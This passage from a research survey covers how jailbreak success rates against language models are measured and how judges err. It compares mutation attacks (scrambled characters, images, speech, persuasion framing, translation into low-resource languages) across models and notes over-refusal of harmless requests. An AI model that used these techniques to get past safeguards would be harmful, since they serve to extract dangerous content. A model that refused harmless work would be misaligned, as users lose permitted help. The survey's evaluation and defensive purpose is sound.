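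Mutations can also lose harmful answers that the plain request would have obtained. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security with its own test platform, tracks these gains and losses for each goal. It used 100 goals, half of them chosen because models often answered them unmodified. The same set of attacks produced new harmful answers at almost the same rate on six hosted models (20.4%) and five models that the researchers ran themselves (21.2%). But the attacks also lost a harmful answer in 20.3% of cases on the self-run models, compared with 4.2% on the hosted ones. The gains and losses nearly cancel for the self-run models, so subtracting the baseline from the overall success rate would suggest that the attacks had almost no effect. Some of the losses occurred because the model could not understand the rewritten request, so they are not evidence of robustness.

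### Goals that are not harmful

Answering a harmless question adds to the attack success rate if the question is on the list of goals, even though the model has not failed. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts intended to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, with ten prompts in each of 16 categories. On a single unmodified attempt, models answered 31% to 52% of the prompts overall and 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many did not violate any reasonable version of the policies. The adult category includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

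They also compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. One asked for something the policy clearly banned, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many of the prompts ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write policy proposals for a candidate, without supplying the details it would need. Llama 3 responded to that prompt by asking for more information. Chu and colleagues concluded that this category had the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. That conclusion doesn't hold if most of the prompts weren't clear violations. The 83% resampling result has the same weakness, since it comes from the same 160 prompts.

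Even if every goal is harmful, rates for different categories may not be comparable, because one category might contain mild requests and another extreme ones. Chouldechova and colleagues know of no principled way in current practice to equalise the difficulty. Repetition is a smaller problem. Nguyen and colleagues used a set of 50 requests that earlier researchers had selected to remove near-duplicates, yet three are requests, in slightly different words, for ways to hack a government database. A model that answers one is likely to answer the others, so the set provides less information than 50 unrelated goals would.

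### How judge errors change the rate

Let *a* be the true success rate for one attempt per goal. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it records as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it records as successes. A recorded success is either a real success that the judge caught, which happens with probability TPR × *a*, or a real failure that it got wrong, with probability FPR × (1 − *a*). Adding the two gives

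expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected success rate is 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. The table shows the calculation for 100 responses from each system, using error rates that fit those figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
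| Real successes recorded as successes | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
| Real failures | 50 | 50 |
| Real failures recorded as successes | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

System A looks 14 points safer because the judge misses more real successes on A and raises more false alarms on B, although the systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. In a study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe replies for harmful answers, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judge errors can also vary between attacks. A mutation that garbles the prompt may lead to garbled replies, and some judges grade those poorly.

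*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low true rates and understates high ones. The crossover is at a true rate of FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 0.40 for system A's error rates and 0.75 for system B's. The overstatement is largest for the most robust models. If a model never gives a harmful answer, *a* is 0 and the expected ASR equals the FPR, so a judge with system B's error rates would report an ASR of 30%.

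An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, as it should. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the error rates from a calibration set of responses that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. In an example from Lee and colleagues with system B's error rates and a reported rate of 30%, the evaluator needs about 200 labelled responses to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide, even with unlimited test responses.

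*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration set for several models without justifying it. For example, correcting system B's result with system A's error rates would give an estimate of (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%.

False positives matter more when each goal is attempted repeatedly, because a single one is enough to count a failed goal as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of goals as successes after 50 attempts each (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming its errors are independent. The total grows more slowly if the judge always makes the same mistake on the same few goals. In either case, a judge that seems accurate on individual responses may be too inaccurate for ASR@N.

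### Refusal strings and model judges

A judge that looks only for stock refusal phrases will miss a refusal that is worded differently. A model asked when the library closes might reply, "The front desk can help with that." The judge would count this as a successful attack because the reply doesn't contain "I'm sorry" or "I can't".

Nguyen and colleagues compared a refusal-string judge with a classifier and a model judge across eight attacks and three open models. The results differed most for an attack that translates the request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under the refusal-string judge, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the model judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the model judge. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and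 found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model judge was not always stricter than the classifier, though. For an attack that wraps the request in nested fictional scenes, the success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the model judge.

Model judges also make mistakes. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) tested three small models, of 8 to 12 billion parameters, by asking each whether a response complied with the request, yes or no. The table shows how often their verdicts disagreed with human labels, averaged over the three models, alongside the figures for a judge that only checks whether the response opens with a refusal phrase.

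| Type of response | Correct verdict | Refusal-phrase judge wrong | Model judges wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic refusal | Failure | 6% | 14% |
| Refusal specific to the request | Failure | 12% | 8% |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | Failure | 0% | 9% |
| Incoherent text | Failure | 100% | 0% |
| Incomplete answer | Success | 0% | 58% |
| Substantive answer | Success | 12% | 62% |

The refusal-phrase judge misjudged every incoherent reply, which is a particular problem for mutations that scramble text. The model judges judged all of those replies correctly but missed more than half of the substantive answers. Their error rates on substantive answers also differed, at 30% for Gemma and 82% for Ministral.

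These differences affect the reported success rates. When Davis and colleagues ran PAIR against a 7B model, its success rate was 8% with Qwen as the judge and 84% with Gemma. For a gradient attack called I-GCG, the rates were 6% and 88%. The judge also guided the attack in these runs, so part of the gap may come from differences in the attack. Larger judges might agree more closely, but Davis and colleagues did not test any.

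Davis and colleagues propose a judge in which one model call reconstructs the request from the response alone. Another call writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. The judge then compares the reconstruction with each decoy and decides which one matches the original request, if either does. The response counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. This method cut the gap between judge models on I-GCG from 82 points to 12 and almost never counted a refusal as a success. It still missed many real answers, so its success rates are probably too low.

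### Checking judges against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested judges on the kind of output that attacks produce. The researchers sent direct requests and four kinds of attack to four open models, kept the responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. People rated only 1,437 of these, or 22%, as harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Four other judges then labelled a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and were only slightly more accurate than chance. Even when the judges agreed almost unanimously, they were sometimes wrong.

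Judges look worse on this sample than they would in ordinary use, because it leaves out every response that StrongREJECT did not flag, including most of the plain refusals. The sample better represents the responses that decide an ASR@N, since a goal counts as a success only when a judge flags at least one response.

Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal in this study, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly flag a response as a success. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed. This correction probably understates Best-of-N's success rate, because a goal with many flagged responses is more likely to have at least one real success among them. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of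 stopping at the first.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, asked judges for ten verdicts on each jailbreak prompt and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". Success rates were 12 to 24 points lower than with a single verdict, and PAIR's fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge's temperature set to 0, the rates did not fall, so the drop came from randomness in the judge. Some of these tests used only ten prompts, so one changed result moves the rate by 10 points. A temperature of 0 makes a judge's verdicts consistent, but the judge can still repeat the same mistake.

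### What a report has to state

Nguyen and colleagues list what another team would need in order to check or repeat a result, and Chouldechova and colleagues make overlapping recommendations. For a mutation attack, a report needs to give at least the following:

- what counts as a success, and whether the percentage refers to attempts or to goals
- the full list of goals, how the testers chose them, and the policy that makes them harmful
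- the model's version, system prompt, temperature and other settings
- the operators, the number of attempts per goal, the rule for stopping, and any calls to other models
- the success rate of the unmodified prompts, both for one attempt and for the same number of attempts as the attack
- the judge's version, instructions, temperature and threshold for success, and whether it also guided the attack
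- the judge's error rates against human labels, separately for each model and each kind of mutation
- how much the result varied when the testers repeated the whole experiment

The most useful thing to publish is a record of every attempt, with its prompt, response and verdict. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need, as in the table of opening hours, and later run a better judge on the same responses. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

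## How do models respond to each kind of mutation?

Changes in every channel can turn some refusals into answers, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model, and translating a request makes some models more likely to refuse it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the December 2024 study that introduced the random search described above, makes the widest comparison of channels. It tested thousands of variants of the same requests as typed text, pictures of text and speech. The models it tested are now old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but its follow-up experiments on why the variants worked are still useful.

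### Characters

The researchers took 159 direct requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests. They made each text variant by combining three operators, which shuffled the middle letters of longer words, changed capitalization at random, and occasionally swapped a character for its neighbour in the standard character code. The library question might become "WhAt tMie dOes tHe lBiarRy cLsoE oN SnuDay?" They picked operators that left the request readable to people even when combined.

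GPT-4o graded the responses. Filters removed responses that were very short or mostly repeated the request, and the researchers then read every response that GPT-4o flagged. They counted a response as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete. The search stopped at the first flagged response that passed the filters. If the researchers then rejected that response, they counted the request as unbroken, although later attempts might have succeeded.

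With up to 10,000 variants per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers sent each plain request once, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the mutations from that of up to 9,999 extra attempts. The effects of the three mutation operators can't be separated either, because the attack applied them together.

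Newer models seem to resist character changes better. In the 20-call test by He and colleagues, Best-of-N succeeded on about one goal in ten with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the 2024 study, it succeeded on 42% of requests with GPT-4o and 34% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 50 variants. The two studies used different budgets and judges, so this is only rough evidence of progress.

### Images of text

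For images, the researchers drew each request as text in a picture without changing its wording or spelling. They varied the text's font, size, colour and position, and scattered coloured blocks over a black background. In a short typed message, they told the model to follow the instructions in the picture. The table shows success rates after 7,200 variants per request in each channel.

| Model | Text | Images | Speech |
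|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 67% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 33% | Not applicable |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | Not applicable |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 25% | 59% |

Image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks on every model, though the two rates were nearly equal on Claude 3 Opus. Legibility may account for part of the gap. A model that can't read small text behind coloured blocks can't answer the request, and the researchers sent images to GPT-4o at the low-detail setting. A lower success rate for images therefore doesn't prove that a model refuses requests in images more reliably.

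### Speech

The spoken requests used human voices, with changes to speed, pitch and volume and added noise, music and other speech. Both Gemini models were 10 or 11 points more vulnerable to speech than to text. GPT-4o was more vulnerable to text, but its speech tests used a separate real-time product, which may have had its own safeguards.

Another experiment in the study compared speech and text with the wording held constant. A second model had written 164 introductory passages to place before a request, and the researchers tried each one typed and spoken. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, 161 of the 164 worked better when spoken, and the average success rate was 34% for speech and 5% for text. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the averages were 6% and 1%. The researchers had kept only passages that worked on at least three of four requests in an earlier search on Gemini 1.5 Flash. If most of those passages came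 from the spoken half of that search, the selection favoured speech.

Changing only one of the speed, pitch, accent or background of a spoken request raised the attack success rate by about 5 points at most. Playing the request at more than three times normal speed cut the rate almost to zero, probably because the models could no longer understand it.

### Mutation compared with repetition

To measure the effect of mutation, the researchers sent each request 500 times unchanged and compared the results with 500 mutated attempts. On text, mutation multiplied the success rate by 3.5 on two of the three models they highlighted and by 22 on the third. (The paper attributes the 22-fold gain to GPT-4o, but its cost table suggests that the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were swapped.) These gains imply that 500 unchanged attempts succeeded on roughly 3% to 19% of requests, far less than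 the 42% or more that plain resampling reached on Llama 2. On speech, mutation raised the success rate threefold on GPT-4o and almost fivefold on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no unmutated image of a request succeeded in 500 tries.

But a variant that had succeeded once usually failed when the researchers sent it again. The paper reports an overall repeat rate of about 20%, with averages of 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. These averages are higher than the typical variant's repeat rate. For speech on Gemini 1.5 Flash, half of the successful recordings worked again no more than about 2% of the time, and a minority of reliable ones raised the mean.

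The researchers also looked for a universal variant, a single set of audio changes that would work on most requests. They tried 480 random sets on all 159 requests with the two Gemini models, and no set succeeded on more than 4% of them. Combining the most promising changes by hand reached 5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Particular changes didn't suit particular topics either. A statistical model given the settings of every change and an encoding of the original recording could barely predict which attempts would succeed, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

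Small adjustments made successful recordings less effective. Speeding up the speech by 10% before applying the same changes made a harmful answer about ten times less likely. Even generating the same changes again lowered the repeat rate from 14.6% to 9.7%. The new file sounded identical, but more than half of its sound samples had slightly different values. This is a problem for hill climbing, which assumes that prompts similar to a good one are also good.

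### Wording and style

Paraphrase on its own seems to have a small effect on current models. Moshood and colleagues confirmed only 19 successes against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested seven open models with harmful requests inside a fixed template, then inside paraphrases of that template. The paraphrases raised success on all seven models for WildGuard requests, by at most 3.7 points, but not for HarmBench requests. Trying several templates succeeded on more requests in total, but the study attributes this to the extra attempts, since each attempt was no more effective.

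Changes to the social setting of a request can have a larger effect. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning on. Each conversation asked how to make one of six regulated chemicals. For each principle, the study compared a persuasive prompt with a neutral one of similar length, tone and context, using 500 conversations for each combination of model, chemical and prompt. Across the 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

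| Principle | What the persuasive prompt used | Neutral | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | An easier, related request first | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour already done | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | A deadline | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | A claim that others commonly do this | 57% | 76% |
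| Unity | A family member as the person asking | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Most of these prompts add material around the request, and commitment adds an earlier exchange, so they are mutations only in a loose sense. Unity is the closest to a small edit. It changed only who was asking and almost doubled compliance.

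Compliance with the neutral prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although the six questions and three models were the same and the surrounding text was supposed to have no persuasive force. In the published example, the neutral prompt for commitment is the bare question, with a rate of 47%. That is higher than the *persuasive* rates for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity, so on these figures, an attacker who began with the bare question would have done worse by adding any of those four settings. The persuasion effect is real in that the matched pairs differ, but much of it only restores compliance that the surrounding scene had reduced.

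Meincke and colleagues also chose chemicals for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the rates could move in either direction. The results therefore provide little evidence about requests that models always refuse. The same group's earlier study of GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before it replies, found a larger rise, from 33% to 72%, but one of the requests in that study only asked the model to insult the user.

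Meincke and colleagues tentatively suggest that models learn from human text how people respond to experts, favours and relatives, and that training on human ratings then rewards agreeable behaviour. This resembles the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. The models sometimes recognised flattery while reasoning, and Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more resistant, but not reliably resistant.

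### Language

In 2023 translation looked like an extremely effective mutation. Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into *low-resource* languages, which have little text available for training, and the success rate on GPT-4 rose from under 1% to 79%. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which describes this result, also cites a 2024 finding by Deng and colleagues that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as those in high-resource languages, even when users weren't attempting an attack. Very high success rates for translation may be too high, however, because when Nguyen and colleagues rescored one translation attack with a better judge, it lost almost all of its successes.

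The safety gap between English and other languages has nearly closed for the strongest current models, at least in common tests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave 14 models a safety score between 0 and 1 on 670 English prompts and on a full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. The other twelve scored 0.03 lower on the full set on average, though three of them scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. The full set appears to include the English prompts, which makes the differences between languages look smaller. If so, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages.

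Models also differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests when only parts of the prompt are translated. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini complied with at most 1.1% of 190 harmful requests, whichever parts the researchers translated. Mistral Small 4 complied with 12% to 25%.

Translating a harmful request still makes it more likely to succeed on some smaller open models. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that translation raised the success rate of HarmBench requests from 0% to 13.7% on Olmo, a fully open model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, but gave 35 (9.3%) to 375 prompts in the other languages. These counts exclude requests for song lyrics. The model could reproduce English lyrics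 but couldn't write fluent Yoruba, so counting its Yoruba failures as refusals would have measured ability instead of safety.

The steepest reported drop in refusals comes from the smallest test, *LSR* (2026), which gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 prompts per language. Each prompt therefore changes the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points. Refusals fell from about 90% in English to 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The failures that *LSR* describes in detail also involved fictional or cultural framing, so language may not have been the only cause.

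#### When English is the weak point

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran a much larger test and found that models were not always less safe outside English. They sent 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, to 61 model configurations (models with particular sampling settings) from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They repeated each prompt ten times, for a total of 1.9 million responses. GPT models were often most vulnerable in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work would predict. But 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones.

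The 22 configurations represent far fewer separate models, because several share one model. Grok accounts for most of the finding. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, which leaves less room for a large gap between languages.

A model might seem safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues checked the Grok responses for this and classified only 2.2% as incomprehension. Correcting for it changed the success rates by less than a percentage point. The same check could matter more for other languages. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested conversations of several turns and found harmful responses nearly as common in Afrikaans as in English. Some other African languages had lower rates but also more irrelevant or garbled replies, so the lower rates probably reflect poor machine translation more than strong safeguards,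 according to the study.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on a second set of prompts, XSafety, with 53 configurations. English was the most vulnerable language for 22 of them, the same number as in the first test. The match is partly a coincidence, because eight GPT configurations joined the list and eight Grok configurations left it. The reversal therefore appears across both sets of prompts and in more than one company's models, but which models show it depends on the prompts.

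A raw success rate can't show whether a failure comes from the model, the language or the individual prompt. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of a safe response is

*P*(safe) = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *g*)])

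The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. The first bracket is the model's general robustness *θ*, adjusted by *δ* for how that model does in the language. The second bracket is how hard the prompt is to handle safely. It combines the prompt's difficulty in English *β*, the extra difficulty of the language for all models *γ*, and a gap *g* specific to this prompt in this language. *α* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, *δ*, *γ* and *g* are all zero.

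Suppose *α* = 1, *θ* = 2 and *β* = 1. The model responds safely in English with probability σ(1), or 73%. If another language adds *γ* = 0.3 and the particular prompt adds *g* = 0.7, the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%, mostly because of the prompt.

In the real data, prompts with extra difficulty of their own were most common in Javanese (44% of the prompts compared) and Swahili (34%), versus 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. These prompts tended to be about physical things, such as theft and weapons, more than abstract ones, such as discrimination.

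Bad translation explained some of the extreme cases. In one, a phrase about starting a car without its key had become "warm a car". Native speakers found notable faults in 11% of the translations they checked, although the dataset's translations were supposed to be native. But translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in *g*. Native speakers also reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. Zhang and colleagues consider such mismatches a plausible but unproven explanation for the gaps, given the small sample.

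#### Refusing harmless requests

A model can achieve a low attack success rate in any language by refusing too much. *How I Aligned Your Model* paired harmful requests with harmless ones that resembled them, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 32% to 45% of the harmless ones. *IndicJR* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, found that wrong refusals clustered in particular pairs of model and language. In some pairs, the model wrongly replied that the user had supplied no usable text. An evaluator who looked only at attack success would have rated such a pair very safe.

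### Formatting and structure

Formatting is hard to test in isolation, because a new layout often suggests a new situation. A question set out as fields in a data file, for example, looks as if it came from a program rather than a person. In the persuasion study, the neutral prompt for scarcity happened to present the request as structured data addressed to a software service. Models complied 54% of the time, compared with 47% for what seems to be the bare question. The difference could come from the layout or from the implied software service.

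A model can also use formatting to infer who is speaking. In the prompt injection experiment quoted by Willison, injected text worked far less often once it stopped resembling the markers that separate speakers. The layout had made the text seem to come from a source with more authority, which is a different weakness from failing to recognise a harmful request in an unusual form. The opening of a model's answer can also affect whether it refuses. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model's refusals were not robust to manipulation of that opening.

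### Differences between current models

Other 2026 tests suggest that the choice of model matters more than any one channel. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the Kimi test, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken. A universal jailbreak has to work across many requests, so this result is compatible with TAP's hundreds of individual successes against Claude Fable 5.

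A model's name may not be enough to identify what a test measured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards, with Fable having extra ones for high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If Fable 5.1 blocks a mutated biology request, those safeguards may be responsible rather than the model's training. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests and few refusals of harmless ones. Safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved these results further, compared with access through the programming interface without a system prompt.

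### Why surface changes matter

One proposed cause is that mutations change the tokens a model receives. The word "library" may be a single token, while "lBiarRy" has to be split into fragments. If a refusal depends partly on recognising familiar tokens, the fragments could weaken that signal while leaving enough for the model to work out the meaning. The character results fit this explanation but don't rule out others, because *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* did not compare edits that change the tokens with edits that don't. The explanation also can't account for why a different font or a higher voice got past refusals, since neither splits words into fragments. A broader explanation is that any change in the input can shift the response, even if no person would notice the change. The recordings that sounded identical but succeeded at different rates support this.

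Wei and colleagues' hypothesis of mismatched generalization attributes these failures to safety training that covers fewer forms of input than the model understands. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) offers some direct evidence that coverage is thin. It audited 21 safety-data resources for Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims of multilingual coverage often didn't hold up when a single language was checked. The audit doesn't show which models were trained on which resources. Zhang and colleagues also found that models' behaviour was more uncertain in low-resource languages, where the same prompt could get both safe and unsafe responses, possibly because safety training covered those languages only partly.

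Grok's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because English is presumably the language that safety training covers best and so should never be the weak point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently, but they don't explain the mechanism. The pattern they found could come from a model trained to be especially helpful in English, or from one that is generally more cautious in languages it handles less well. Their data suggest that gaps in coverage matter less between topics than between languages, because configurations that refused one type of harm generally refused the others. The evidence for this tendency was strong in their main set of prompts and borderline in XSafety.

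*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* favours added randomness as the explanation for its results. Each mutation slightly changes which replies are likely, and an attacker who tries enough mutations eventually gets a harmful reply. The low repeat rate, the failure to find universal variants and the results at temperature 0 all fit this explanation. At temperature 0, resampling unmutated text requests gained almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Mutated text requests still worked, with final success rates 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1, so the mutations were supplying variety that sampling no longer did.

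If mutations only add variety, the average mutated prompt should do no better than the plain one, and any gain should appear only over many attempts. If they move a request outside what safety training covers, the average attempt should also succeed more often. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports results of both kinds. Extra templates broke more requests without making each attempt more effective, which fits the first explanation. Translation raised the attack success rate on Olmo from 0% to 13.7% using only the model's most likely response to each prompt, which suggests that the model is more vulnerable to translated requests.

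## Do mutations also break ordinary tasks?

Mutations also make models give wrong answers to ordinary questions. Typos and similar damage lowered the scores of two leading 2025 models on multiple-choice tests by 6 to 9 percentage points, while paraphrases usually lower scores less. Some of the reported losses come from flaws in the testing, because a mutation can change the right answer and a crude scoring program can mark a right answer wrong.

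### Measuring lost accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about opening hours, first in their original wording and then with typos.

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong originally | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Accuracy falls by 8 points, from 80% to 72%. The *performance drop rate* expresses the loss relative to the starting accuracy, which helps when comparing models that start from different levels:

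performance drop rate = 1 − (accuracy after / accuracy before) = 1 − 72/80 = 10%

Neither figure shows all the changes, because the 4 answers that improved offset 4 of the 12 that got worse. *Robust accuracy* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every version tested, here 68%. It can only stay the same or fall as the evaluator adds versions, so it means little without the number of versions. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) also gives an "attack success rate" for ordinary tasks, which is the share of originally right answers that an attack turns wrong. Here that rate is 12/80, or 15%, and it doesn't involve harmful requests.

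### Results from 2023

In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) mutated the instruction for a task but not the input. For example, they might alter the sentence telling a model to classify a film review as positive or negative, but not the review. They used seven attacks to produce 4,788 mutated prompts for 13 datasets, covering tasks such as translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. Many of the attacks searched for the changes that reduced performance the most, so the results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary typing mistakes.

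Replacing words with similar ones did the most damage, with an average performance drop rate of 31% to 33%. Typos caused a drop of 17% to 21%, and irrelevant text at the end of the instruction caused a drop of 11% to 12%. The drop was 69% for Vicuna 13B, 51% for Llama 2 13B, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. GPT-4's figure is probably too low. Attacking it directly cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues reused the prompts they had made for ChatGPT, and mutated prompts generally did much less harm to models other than the one they were made for.

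Changing only the layout of a prompt also affected accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) tested 320 formats, which differed in details such as spacing and separators, on 53 tasks. The median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 17 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6 points for GPT-3.5. On the most sensitive task, the gaps were 88 and 56 points. Testing more formats widens the gap between best and worst. Going from 10 to 20 formats would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

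### Newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including two commercial ones from 2025, on mutated versions of standard benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most damaging mutation of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word damage | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
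|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaging words in the prompt hurt the commercial models about as much as the open ones. Paraphrasing did little harm to models other than GPT-5, possibly because the language model that wrote the paraphrases made the wording more standard. A single mutation changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, which matters to anyone choosing a model by its benchmark score.

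Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between versions of the same question

Suppose a model answers two questions, each worded in two ways, and gets one question right in both wordings and the other right in only one. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the difference between the questions and 0.125, or two thirds, from the difference between wordings. In the real data, the share from wording was around half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so part of this share may be chance variation in the replies. A large share also doesn't imply many wrong answers, since a very accurate model has little total variance.

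Prompt mutations can reduce accuracy much more in smaller models. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random word changes lowered accuracy by 7% of its starting value for GPT-5-nano and by 36% for Gemma-2-2B. Polite wording did not improve accuracy for most models.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, adapted the PromptRobust attacks to models that take both images and text. They collected 1,000 questions with long wording from a university-level benchmark, then damaged characters, replaced words or inserted random strings. GPT-4o's responses changed for more than 30% of questions under each kind of attack, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses changed least. These figures measure changes in responses rather than errors. In the table of opening hours, at least 16 responses changed although accuracy fell by only 8 points, and a response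 can also change from one wrong answer to another.

#### Requiring every answer to be right

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on current models. It tests them on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout but require the same skill.

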